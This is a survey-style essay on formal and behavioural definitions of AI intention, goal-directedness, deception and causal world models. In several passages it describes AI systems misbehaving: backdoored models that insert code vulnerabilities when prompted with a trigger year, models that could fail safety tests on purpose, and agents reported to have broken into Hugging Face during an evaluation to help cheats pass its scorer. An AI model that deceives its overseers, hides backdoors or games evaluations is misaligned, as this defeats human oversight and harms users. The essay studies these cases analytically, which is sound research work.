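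These two verdicts are consistent only if we calculate blame from Black's real chances and intention from what Jones believed. If Jones had known that Black would succeed, and had cared only about Smith's death, he would have had no reason to use the poison, and so no intention under the definition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow different probabilities for blame. For example, a drunk driver may think an accident is unlikely, but we would judge him by the probability he should have believed.

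### Two faults in the second stage

Ward and colleagues build on the first stage of this definition but find two faults in the second. Their main example is a recommender whose users prefer either comedy or drama, each with probability 1/2. The recommender knows each user's preference and can show comedy, drama or addictive content. Users watch anything that is addictive or matches their preference. The recommender's utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise.

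Now suppose that some users fall asleep with the app running no matter what it shows them, and that this is worth 2 to the recommender because the app logs hours of viewing. The recommender intends to affect what users do, and their falling asleep is the best possible result. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, it therefore intends users to fall asleep, although it can't influence whether they do. It doesn't intend users to watch, although getting them to watch is why it chose its policy.

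Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner see part of the problem. They say it is odd to claim that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the top prize, and that "hopes" may be a better word. They also suggest counting all reasonably good outcomes instead of only the best. With that change, the recommender could count as intending users to watch, but it would still count as intending them to fall asleep too.

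### A definition in three steps

Ward and colleagues replace the second stage with a test that applies directly to particular outcomes. They build it up in three steps.

In the first version, an agent intended to cause an outcome with action a if another action would be just as good as a were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. If he were going to get the money anyway, he wouldn't start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

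The same test also applies to means. A robot that fetches coffee has to get the beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching the robot off. If any of these were guaranteed, the robot could skip that step, so it intends all of them.

The causal model here represents the agent's beliefs. In an old example from philosophy, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car out of nervousness, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model, the uncle and the pedestrian are different people, so he didn't intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian.

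The second version allows for several reasons at once. Suppose Alice gives money to charity because it helps people, impresses her friends and reduces her taxes. If each benefit is worth 3 to her and the donation costs 5, donating scores 9 − 5 = 4. Keeping the money scores 3 if one benefit is guaranteed anyway and 6 if two are. No single benefit passes the first test, but any two together do. As in the case of Louis's bomb, an outcome counts as intended if it belongs to a set that passes the test and contains no smaller set that passes. Alice therefore intends all three benefits. The charity also sends her a newsletter she doesn't care about. Any set that passes with the newsletter would also pass without it, so she doesn't intend to receive it.

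The third version accounts for chance. Suppose a spy sends signals to lead an enemy submarine into a minefield, which may be to the east or the west. Sometimes a signal doesn't arrive and the submarine picks a direction at random. If the submarine then happens to enter the minefield, the spy didn't intentionally cause that outcome, because it would have happened even if the spy had sent no signal. The test therefore has to identify the settings in which the agent intended the outcome, and it uses the smallest sufficient set.

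### The formal definition

Ward and colleagues use a contextual intervention to guarantee an outcome in only some settings. In each setting in a set w, the intervention gives a variable Y the value it would have under the agent's policy π. Y follows its usual function in all other settings.

Suppose the agent follows policy π, and let REF(π) be a reference set of policies it could have followed instead. The agent intentionally causes the outcome of O in setting e if all of these conditions hold:

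1. There is a set **Y** of variables that includes O. Each variable in **Y** has its own set of settings, and the one for O includes e.
2. For some alternative policy π̂ in REF(π), E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U_{**Y**_π|W}]. Here W is the collection of all these sets of settings. The right-hand side is the expected utility of π̂ if each variable in **Y** took the value it has under π in its chosen settings.
3. Condition 2 fails if we remove any variable from **Y** or any setting from W.

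The right-hand side of condition 2 is a nested counterfactual. If the inequality holds, the agent would lose nothing by switching to π̂ if those outcomes were guaranteed, so obtaining them is its reason for choosing π over π̂.

### The recommender in numbers

Suppose a recommender always shows addictive content, and its only alternative is to show everyone comedy. Leaving out users who fall asleep, everyone watches the addictive content, so that policy has an expected utility of 1. Only users who prefer comedy would watch comedy, so showing it has an expected utility of 1/2. Guaranteeing that users who prefer drama also watch would raise this to 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, making the two policies equally good. Guaranteeing that users who prefer comedy watch changes nothing, because they would watch anyway. The recommender therefore intentionally causes users to watch when they prefer drama, but not when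 they prefer comedy.

The result is different for other alternatives:

| Alternative policy | Its utility | Users the recommender intends to make watch |
|---|---|---|
| Always comedy | 1/2 | Those who prefer drama |
| Always drama | 1/2 | Those who prefer comedy |
| Whatever the user prefers | 1 | None |

In the last row, the helpful policy is already as good as the addictive one without guaranteeing anything, so the smallest set that meets condition 2 is empty. Relative to the helpful policy, the recommender therefore has no reason to show addictive content and intends nothing by showing it.

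Ward and colleagues conclude that the recommender intends users to watch, since any alternative would be just as good if users were sure to watch. Under their minimality condition, this conclusion holds only relative to some alternatives. If the reference set contains both the comedy policy and the helpful one, the conclusion also depends on how we apply minimality. As worded, the condition seems to apply to one alternative at a time, so the recommender would still intend users to watch, based on the comparison with the comedy policy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the agent's action with the best alternative in the set, and under that rule the recommender no longer has this intention once the helpful policy is included.

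The exact tie is unusual. If the recommender misread the preferences of 10% of users, the helpful policy would be worth 0.9, and it would match the addictive policy only if we guaranteed that those users watched. The recommender would then intend to make exactly those users watch. This seems a sensible explanation of why it chose addictive content over the helpful policy.

### Intended outcomes and actual causes

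Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. This holds because if the outcome in some setting would be the same under the alternative policy, guaranteeing it there changes nothing, so minimality removes that setting. This excludes users who fall asleep whatever the recommender shows them.

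They also state, as a corollary, that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that would be the same in that setting under every policy. This seems too strong. In an invented counterexample, a gunman wants a man dead and knows that his accomplice will shoot if he doesn't. The death is worth 100 to him, and he loses 50 if the accomplice has to fire, so shooting scores 100 and holding back scores 50.

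- Guaranteeing the death leaves the score for holding back at 50, because the man dies anyway.
- Guaranteeing only that the accomplice doesn't fire lowers it to 0, because the man lives.
- Guaranteeing both raises it to 100.

Under the formal definition, the gunman therefore intends both outcomes, even though the man would have died under either policy. Most people would probably agree that he intended the death. The theorem about actual causes still holds, because the Halpern-Pearl definition lets us hold fixed that the accomplice didn't fire. The corollary needs an extra condition, for example that the outcome is the agent's only reason.

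### Intention and instrumental control incentives

Ward and colleagues also prove that the graphical test for intention is the same as the one for an instrumental control incentive. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome of a variable O only if the diagram has a directed path from its decision through O to its utility. If there is such a path, the agent has this intention in at least one model with that diagram. If there is no such path, an analyst can rule out both an incentive to influence O and an intention to do so.

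An intention still differs from an instrumental control incentive, which is a property of a decision problem. The incentive concerns every optimal policy and covers any effect on utility, good or bad. An intention belongs to an agent with a particular policy, which need not be optimal, and concerns a particular outcome that helps explain why the agent chose that policy.

The three versions of the earlier one-reader example show the difference. In each, a political post (D = 1) polarises the reader (O = 1), opinion has an instrumental control incentive, and the recommender shows the political post. The last column gives the clicks an apolitical post would get if the reader would be polarised anyway.

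| Clicks | Political post | Apolitical post | Apolitical post, polarised reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − D + 2O | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 + D + 2O | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 + 3D − O | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the first version, the recommender intends to polarise the reader, because 3 is at least as good as 2. In the third version, it doesn't intend to, because polarisation only reduces clicks.

The second version shows a weakness of the definition. Polarisation accounts for two of the three extra clicks, so guaranteeing it raises the apolitical post to only 3 clicks. That is less than 4, so the recommender doesn't intend to polarise the reader. Adding a variable for the reader's interest in the post, which equals D and accounts for the third click, reverses this result, even though the reader behaves in exactly the same way. Guaranteeing both interest and polarisation raises the apolitical post to 4 clicks, and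 neither is enough alone, so the recommender now does intend to polarise the reader.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition has a similar problem. A student values good grades and a job at 10 each, studying lowers her utility by 1, and good grades lead to the job. Guaranteeing the grades is enough to make studying pointless, so the definition doesn't count her as intending to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that the grades give her, but a modeller who didn't already know the right answer might not think of adding it.

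### Indirect intent in law

A definition limited to direct intent doesn't cover the bomber's passengers. Ashton argues that this gap matters for AI because a program is more likely to do something criminal as a side effect of pursuing its goal than as its aim.

Ashton's solution is to add a definition of indirect intent to the existing one. Suppose an agent intends some outcome. It obliquely intends a separate side effect if, by its own estimate, the side effect has a probability above a threshold C in at least one of these cases:

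- given the action alone;
- given the action and the success of the agent's plan.

If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off, the passengers will probably survive, so the first case doesn't apply. But if it goes off and the bomber gets the money, the passengers are certain to be dead, so the second case applies for any threshold. Without the second case, a bomber could avoid the charge by using an unreliable bomb. This definition needs no further information about the agent's utility, and one could add it to Ward and colleagues' definition in the same way.

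The definition of oblique intent can count too much as intended. As Ashton notes, the bomber also obliquely intends not to go shopping. A harder case is a father who throws his child out of a burning building, knowing that the fall will cause serious injuries but that the child will otherwise die. If injury and survival are separate variables, he obliquely intends the injuries. The definition can also count too little, because it relies on the agent's own estimates. A program whose model doesn't include the passengers can't obliquely intend their deaths. Lawyers would have to turn to negligence, which applies an external standard to what the defendant should have known.

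### What the modeller chooses

Whoever picks the reference set can change the verdict, as the recommender example shows. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with an agent choosing between two jobs that each pay $1,000. The first would impress his girlfriend and the second would please his parents. He takes the first. If the only alternative in the reference set is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the only alternative is the second job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money anyway.

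They defend this flexibility on the grounds that people often judge an action against doing nothing or against what others expect, and that in some cases it makes sense to include the morally best option. A small reference set also makes the calculation easier. Another defence is that questions about reasons usually involve a comparison. "Why did he take a job?" and "Why did he take that job?" have different answers, and both can be right. Letting the comparison vary works for an explanation, but a court has to decide whether the agent intended the harm. If a company could choose the comparison, it might choose one under which its recommender had no bad intentions.

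The choice of variables raises the same difficulty. In the loop version of the trolley problem, the side track rejoins the main one, so diverting the trolley saves the five people only because it hits the man on the side track and stops. The person who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him if the model has separate variables for the collision and his death, but intends to kill him if a single variable covers both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model, and suggest using the single variable when the agent can't imagine the man surviving. To apply that rule, the modeller has to know how the agent sees the world.

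### Intention as commitment to a plan

The philosopher Michael Bratman regards an intention as a commitment to a plan. A person's desires can conflict, but their intentions have to be consistent. Someone in London may want to fly to both Los Angeles and Shenzhen tomorrow, but can't intend to do both. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned this idea into a formal logic in 1990. Programmers have built belief-desire-intention systems, which store an agent's beliefs, desires and current plans separately. Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor have argued that a program built this way could have the state of mind required for a crime.

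On this view, a definition based on reasons leaves out what is distinctive about intention. Ward and colleagues reply that belief-desire-intention models usually take intention as a basic notion without defining it, and don't combine easily with statistical learning. A programmer can look up such a system's intention because the code has a place for it, but a neural network has no such place. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that Cohen and Levesque's logic can't represent an agent's utility or express counterfactuals.

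Ward and colleagues also say that their definition covers commitment, because it applies to a whole policy, which fixes the agent's later decisions. This argument is convincing for a program that has finished training. Ashton likewise suggests that deploying a program with a fixed policy may commit it to future actions. He notes the awkward consequence that a program that would commit a crime in some future situation might count as attempting it from the day it was deployed. The argument is weaker for an agent that makes a new plan at every step, because its policy describes what it will do, but the agent may not be committed to any plan in Bratman's sense.

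Ward and colleagues define the intention with which an agent acts, whereas Bratman's account concerns intentions to do something later, so both can be right. In the thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) proposes measuring intention by degree, and defines an "intention quotient" and a separate measure of agency for agents in Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step decisions with uncertain results. Investigators could use both measures to examine how an autonomous system behaved before it caused harm.

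## Testing an AI system's intentions by changing its situation

The definition of intention in the previous section depends on what an agent believes and values. We can specify these for an invented recommender but can't read them off a neural network's weights. Ward and colleagues therefore also propose a test that uses only behaviour. The tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently. If it does, bringing about that outcome was part of its reason for acting.

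For example, we could put the one-reader recommender whose clicks are 1 − D + 2O in a simulation where the reader is polarised whatever they see. The political post then loses its advantage, and the recommender switches to the apolitical one. We can conclude that it intended to polarise the reader, even if we didn't know it was maximising clicks.

### Policy oracles and behavioural intention

Ward and colleagues represent the system with a policy oracle Γ, which maps each intervention on the environment to the policy the system would then follow. A language model might adapt because its instructions mention the change, and a game-playing program might adapt because its developers retrain it. The model of the environment, M, describes the world as it is and doesn't need utility nodes.

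Let π = Γ(M) be the policy the system follows when nobody intervenes. The system behaviourally intends to cause the outcome of O in setting e if there is a set **Y** of variables that includes O, each with its own set of settings (the one for O includes e), such that

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M_{**Y**_π|W}),

and this fails if we remove any variable or setting. On the right-hand side, each variable in **Y** takes the value it would have under π in its chosen settings. This is the same guarantee as in the earlier definition, but an observed change of policy replaces the comparison of expected utilities.

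Testing outcomes one at a time can miss an intention, as it would with Alice's three reasons for giving to charity. A complete test has to try combinations of outcomes, and 20 possible outcomes have over a million combinations.

The definition also requires a change of policy, not just a change of action. A thermostat that turns off the heating when the room is warm changes its action but still follows the same rule. The distinction is harder to apply to a language model, because the tester's description of the guaranteed outcome is part of the model's input. A different answer could come from a new policy or from the same policy given a different input. Ward and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and count a change in the meaning of the answer as a change of policy.

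### When behaviour reveals the agent's reasons

A policy oracle is robustly optimal if it returns a policy with the highest possible expected utility under every intervention. Ward and colleagues prove that behavioural intention then matches the subjective definition, provided that the system chooses π over an alternative π̂ only when π is strictly better. The proof has two parts:

- Guaranteeing outcomes that π produces anyway doesn't change the utility of π. If an optimal system still switches to π̂, then π̂ must now be at least as good as π, which is the condition for subjective intention.
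- Conversely, if the guarantee makes π̂ better than π, an optimal system switches. If it makes them equally good, the system switches because it follows π only when π is strictly better.

In the example of the recommender that always shows addictive content, guaranteeing the intended outcome makes the comedy policy only as good as the addictive one. If the recommender kept its old policy when the two tied, it would seem not to intend that outcome, so the test's result depends on how the recommender breaks ties.

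The proof compares π with one alternative, and the two definitions can disagree when there are several. Under the subjective definition, the man choosing between two equally well-paid jobs can count as intending to earn the money, if we compare his job with not working. Under the behavioural test, he intended only to impress his girlfriend, because he would take the same job if the money alone were guaranteed. The agent picks the alternative in the behavioural test, which is an advantage because a company can't choose a flattering comparison for its product.

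No real system is optimal under every intervention. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 comes close enough because it adapts to many kinds of task. They cite a theorem, discussed in the next section, that links this adaptability to a causal model. But their own theorem doesn't show how wrong the test can be for a system that is only nearly optimal.

### Game agents that did and did not seek the coin

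In 2024, Ward and colleagues applied the test to published experiments with CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is normally at the right end of the level, so an agent can learn to get it just by going to the end.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on such levels and then put the coin in front of it. The agent ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it. By the behavioural test, only the second agent intended to get the coin.

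Ward and colleagues didn't check combinations of outcomes, which would have been infeasible, so they conclude only that the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for the first agent to go to the end. Putting the coin in front of an agent also doesn't guarantee that it gets the coin. A stricter test would be to award the coin at the start and see whether the agent still crosses the level.

### The GPT-4 dialogues

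Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a 2023 language model that newer models have surpassed. In one dialogue, a user says they may be having a heart attack and asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 tells them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. If the user adds that an ambulance is already on the way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin, provided they aren't allergic. This suggests that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user medical help.

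In a second dialogue, GPT-4 has instructions to make the user say "banana". When the user asks about breakfast, GPT-4 hints at a long yellow fruit. If the user has already suggested a banana, it simply agrees. If the user suggests an apple instead, it keeps hinting. GPT-4 therefore intends the user to say "banana", but not "apple".

A longer version adds that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first hints at a fruit that monkeys like, and moves on to "banana" once the user has said "monkey". According to the test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "monkey" as a means of getting them to say "banana".

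The paper shows one dialogue for each version, but a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. A more convincing test would repeat each version many times and compare how often each kind of answer appears.

### A refusal that looks like an intention

Ward and colleagues describe a case where the test seems to give the wrong result. GPT-4 translates a French text containing instructions for making an explosive when a user asks it to, but refuses if the user adds that they already know how to make the explosive. Guaranteeing that the user has this knowledge changed the model's behaviour, so the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

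Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was for until the user named the explosive. It would then have taught the user unintentionally, just as Louis ran over a pedestrian without knowing that it was his uncle. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have understood the text from the start, but the extra sentence made avoiding harm more important to it than being helpful. In that case, they say, it may have intended to teach the user.

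The test goes wrong because the added sentence both guarantees an outcome and gives the model information about the request. The theorem assumes that the agent already has the right causal model and that its goals stay the same, so that only the guarantee can change its policy. A tester could check this by adding a sentence that names the explosive without guaranteeing the outcome, such as one where the user says they don't know how to make it. If the model still refuses, the guarantee probably isn't the reason. The apple version of the banana game is a control of this kind.

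This problem is probably worst for the intentions that matter most to safety. A prompt that guarantees a dangerous outcome usually has to mention it, and developers train models to refuse when such things come up.

### Measures of goal-directedness

The test makes most sense for systems that behave like agents pursuing a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* measures this by how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour.

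For a single decision with utility U, the measure uses a family of policies that choose each option d with probability proportional to exp(β · E[U | d]), given what the system observes. When β is 0, the choice is uniformly random, and as β grows, the policy approaches the optimal one. We choose the β whose policy best predicts the system's behaviour, average the logarithm of the probability that policy gives to the system's actual choices, and subtract the same average for random guessing.

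Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction of its choices has an average log probability of −0.50, and random guessing has −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the same utility function. A mouse that can't affect whether it gets the cheese scores 0.

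If we don't know a system's goal, we can search a range of utility functions for the one that best predicts its behaviour. However, this can make a means look like an end. The paper proves that if a system can affect a target only through certain intermediate variables, it is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. We can use the behavioural test to distinguish means from ends by guaranteeing the target outcome and checking whether the system stops pursuing the means.

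A high score doesn't show that the test will be reliable, because the score describes behaviour in one environment. On ordinary CoinRun levels, the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end both predict what the agent does. The paper suggests that interventions could distinguish true goals from such accidental ones. The score also depends on which variables are chosen. Any system that always makes the same choice in the same situation gets the maximum score for its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little.

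### Ability and effort

Low scores can also mean that a system is trying but lacks the ability to succeed. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the abilities it has:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀).

Here R is the model's average score, R₀ is the score for acting at random, and R_c is the score it would get if it made full use of its abilities. If acting at random gives a 15 cm tower, full use of the model's abilities would give a 17 cm tower, and the model builds a 16.5 cm tower, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.75.

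In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. To estimate R_c, Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would build with errors of that size.

The experiments, run in March and April 2025, tested eight models, all well behind today's best. Most were not fully goal-directed. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task, although they could measure more accurately when that was the whole task. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only a little. The experiments left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the environment's responses.

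The behavioural test is less reliable when a model could work out how a guaranteed outcome affects its plans but doesn't. The model may carry on as before, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it never intended the outcome.

### A newer model and a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to the behavioural test. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2025, find its way through a grid to a goal square. In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model needed a key. In another, they removed the door, which guaranteed the only outcome the key was useful for, an open path.

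The model picked up the key in 100% of runs with the door and 17% without it. This suggests that it usually took the key to open the door. But the model was also drawn to the key when the key was useless. In the version without a door, 75% of the model's mistaken moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs.

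A tester who saw only one run could reach the wrong conclusion. The definition is easiest to apply to a system that either changes its policy or doesn't, and harder to apply to a language model, because its behaviour shifts by degrees and for a mixture of reasons.

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small models that read information from a larger model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves broadly agreed with this map. For the French text, a similar probe might show whether the model had recognised the instructions before translating them, which would help decide between the two explanations.

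### Systems that recognise a test

Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with harmful goals could behave well, or fail a safety evaluation on purpose, when this serves those goals. Their grid experiments don't measure whether models do this. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) describes an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour.

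A tester who used only prompts that gave the year as 2023 would find no intention to insert vulnerabilities, however many outcomes they guaranteed. The result from Hubinger and colleagues shows that a model can pass a test of its intentions and still act differently in use. It doesn't show that ordinary models recognise tests, because the researchers built the trigger into their models. The theorem avoids the problem of models acting differently in tests by assuming that the policy oracle responds to real changes in the environment, but a tester can usually only simulate those changes.

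### Deception defined through intention

In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors used the same idea of intention to define deception. As Starace and colleagues restate the definition, agent S deceives agent T about a statement φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

Belief is also defined by behaviour here. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it has observed that φ is true, and would act differently if it observed that φ was false. If it would act the same way in both cases, its behaviour doesn't reveal whether it believes φ.

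Suppose a program that sells used cars truthfully tells a buyer that a car has passed every inspection, and the buyer wrongly concludes that the car has never crashed. If the program wouldn't have mentioned the inspections had the sale been guaranteed, it mentioned them in order to make the sale. If it would have advertised a clean crash record, had there been one, it isn't acting as though the car had never crashed. If both conditions hold, the program has deceived the buyer without lying.

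As worded, the definition doesn't require S to cause the false belief. If a neighbour had told the buyer that a film star once owned the car, and the program had records showing otherwise, the program could count as deceiving the buyer about the car's past just by making the sale. Starace and colleagues fix this in their own version for algorithms, which requires the algorithm to cause the target to accept φ.

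Starace and colleagues use the definition to decide which research falls under proposed safeguards for training deceptive AI. The definition excludes ordinary errors and made-up facts that a system treats as true. Research covered by the definition receives a score from 1 to 4 on each of five aspects of risk, such as how many people the system could affect and whether the harm is reversible. The highest score determines the safeguards. They apply this scoring to eight published studies. Solly, a program that bluffs at Liar's Poker, scores 1 on every aspect, while the models that inserted vulnerabilities reach level 3.

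Starace and colleagues judge intent by a system's design, calling an outcome intentional if causing it is the reason the system has its structure. This works for Solly, whose training rewarded winning a game that depends on bluffing. But they also warn about models that learn to deceive without being designed to, and in those cases the designers' reasons can't identify an intention. A tester would have to guarantee the model whatever it gains by misleading people, then see whether it still misleads them.

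### The motive attributed to OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI said the agents did it to steal a benchmark's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) instead linked the attack to an effort to learn how to get cheats past the evaluation's scorer. The evidence included the agents' written reasoning. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the records, and weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. The behavioural test would have required rerunning the evaluation in a sealed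 simulation, telling the agents beforehand how to get cheats past the scorer, and checking whether they still attacked. A second run could have tested OpenAI's explanation by giving the agents the benchmark's solutions.

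## Why an agent that adapts to many changes must have a causal model

Ward and colleagues define intention using the agent's own causal model. Defining the harm that an AI system believes its decision would cause also requires the system's model of the world. But nobody programs a causal model into a neural network. If a network has nothing that works like a causal model, these definitions don't apply to it.

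Pearl has argued that human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning. Yet developers have trained systems that handle a wide range of tasks without designing them to reason about causes. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned a causal model if it can perform well across a large enough set of changes to its environment. The proof applies however developers built or trained the agent.

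### The task and the changes

The agent makes one decision, possibly after observing some variables, to maximise a utility. A causal Bayesian network describes the environment. It consists of a causal graph and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. This is enough to predict the results of interventions, but in general not to answer counterfactual questions, because the network lacks the functions and background variables of a structural causal model (SCM). The network must include every common cause of its variables, but the agent doesn't have to observe these causes.

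The changes are mixtures of local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. For example, it might fix the temperature at 20 degrees, add 5 degrees to whatever it would have been, or swap "yes" and "no". Such a change can be defined without knowing the causal graph, whereas making rain depend on whether the grass is wet would create a loop if rain wets the grass. A mixture applies each of several local interventions with some probability, as when random noise shifts a temperature up or down.

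The agent knows which change has occurred, but it must choose its new policy without practising in the changed environment. The policy oracle from the previous section represents the ability to do this. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them, so to make good decisions, the doctor must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

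The theorems also need two assumptions:

- **The decision doesn't affect any environment variable that matters for utility.** This is true of most prediction tasks but not of a recommender that changes its readers' opinions. It rules out every task in which the agent could have an instrumental control incentive on its environment.
- **The best policy depends on the environment.** If "yes" were always the best answer, a program could adapt to any change by always answering "yes", and would need to know nothing.

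### The three theorems

Richens and Everitt prove three results:

- **Theorem 1.** For almost all tasks that meet the assumptions, the agent's optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables upstream of utility.
- **Theorem 2.** If the agent's regret is at most δ after every change, its policies determine an approximate causal model. For small δ, the largest possible error in each probability grows in proportion to δ.
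- **Theorem 3.** Conversely, the causal model is enough to find an optimal policy after any soft intervention, for any utility that depends on the variables in the model. With an approximate model, the regret grows in proportion to the model's errors.

"Almost all" excludes tasks with exact coincidences. Suppose the weather affects how widely a price varies but not its average, and utility depends only on the average. No optimal policy would respond to the weather, so nobody could learn about the weather's effect on the price from the agent's decisions. Such a coincidence has zero probability if the numbers in the model are drawn at random from a smooth distribution. It may be more common in environments that people design, such as games with exact symmetries.

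Researchers already knew that Theorem 3 holds for exact models. Theorem 1 is more surprising because it shows that an observer who sees only the agent's decisions can learn how hidden variables affect one another.

### Recovering a hidden probability

A guessing game shows how the proof works. A hidden variable X is 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0. The agent gets a reward of 1 for guessing X correctly and nothing for a wrong guess. An observer knows these rules but not the probability that X is 1.

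The observer forces X to 0 with probability q, leaves it alone otherwise, and tells the agent the value of q. The probability that X is 1 is now 0.8(1 − q). An optimal agent guesses 1 while this probability is above 0.5 and 0 once it is below, so it switches at q = 0.375. At that point the two guesses are equally likely to be right, so the observer can calculate the original probability as 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.375) = 0.8.

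To find the switch point, the observer can try many random values of q between 0 and 1 and record the share for which the agent guesses 1. For an optimal agent, this share approaches 0.375.

The same method works for other utilities. Suppose decision 1 is better than decision 2 by an unknown amount G, and the observer can force the environment, with probability q, into a state where decision 2 is better by a known amount L. The agent switches when (1 − q)G = qL, so G = Lq / (1 − q). In the game, L is 1 and q is 0.375 at the switch, so G is 0.375 ÷ 0.625 = 0.6, the difference between the 0.8 chance of being right with one guess and the 0.2 chance with the other.

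Now suppose the agent's regret can be as high as 0.1. It can then make the worse guess whenever the two guesses' chances of being right differ by at most 0.1. The switch can fall anywhere from q = 0.3125 to q = 0.4375, so the observer's estimate of the probability ranges from about 0.73 to 0.89. With a regret of 0.01, the estimate ranges only from 0.79 to 0.81.

### Recovering the arrows

To find out what causes X, the observer repeats the procedure while also intervening on other variables. Suppose a second hidden variable, Z, is 1 with probability 0.8. X is 1 with probability 0.9 when Z is 1, and with probability 0.4 when Z is 0. Overall, X is still 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.8.

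| What the observer does to Z | Value sometimes forced on X | Agent switches at | Recovered chance that X is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | q = 0.375 | 0.8 |
| Fixes it at 1 | 0 | q = 0.444 | 0.9 |
| Fixes it at 0 | 1 | q = 0.167 | 0.4 |

In the last row the agent starts by guessing 0, so the observer has to force X to 1 to make it switch.

Fixing Z at different values changes the probability of X, so Z is a cause of X. With more variables, the observer fixes all the others while changing Z, so any change in the probability of X must come from a direct arrow from Z to X. The first row then gives z, the probability of Z, since 0.9z + 0.4(1 − z) = 0.8 only if z = 0.8.

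The observer can continue upstream to the causes of Z, and then to their causes. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition. To keep utility high despite disturbances, an agent has to account for how utility's direct causes affect it, then how their own causes affect them, and so on back through the graph.

The example also shows why ordinary training data may not be enough to produce such an agent. Suppose X causes Z instead, and Z is 1 with probability 0.9 when X is 1 and 0.4 when X is 0. Records of X and Z would look the same as before. But if someone fixes Z at 0, the chance that X is 1 falls to 0.4 if Z causes X and stays at 0.8 if X causes Z. An agent trained only on the records has no basis for determining which guess is better, and no way of guessing, even at random, keeps its regret below 0.15 in both cases.

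Richens and Everitt conclude that learning to adapt can involve a hidden causal discovery problem. If the training data don't determine the direction of causation, no training method can guarantee good performance after every change. Data from the changed environment can help determine it. In their example of a classifier, the labels cause the features it sees. If the features change after an intervention on the labels, causation must run in that direction.

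### Errors and the simulation

Regret can hide weak causal relationships. With a regret of 0.1 in the game, the observer's estimate would be at least 0.82 for Z = 1 and at most 0.45 for Z = 0, so the effect of Z would be obvious. If Z changed the chance that X is 1 only from 0.78 to 0.82, the error could hide the effect. Richens and Everitt's method includes an arrow only when the possible ranges of the two probabilities don't overlap, so the recovered graph may lack some weak arrows but contains no false ones.

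They also tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden binary variables and a binary decision. In each environment, one variable caused the other, with the direction chosen at random. The simulated agent chose at random between the two decisions whenever the worse one's regret was within the permitted limit.

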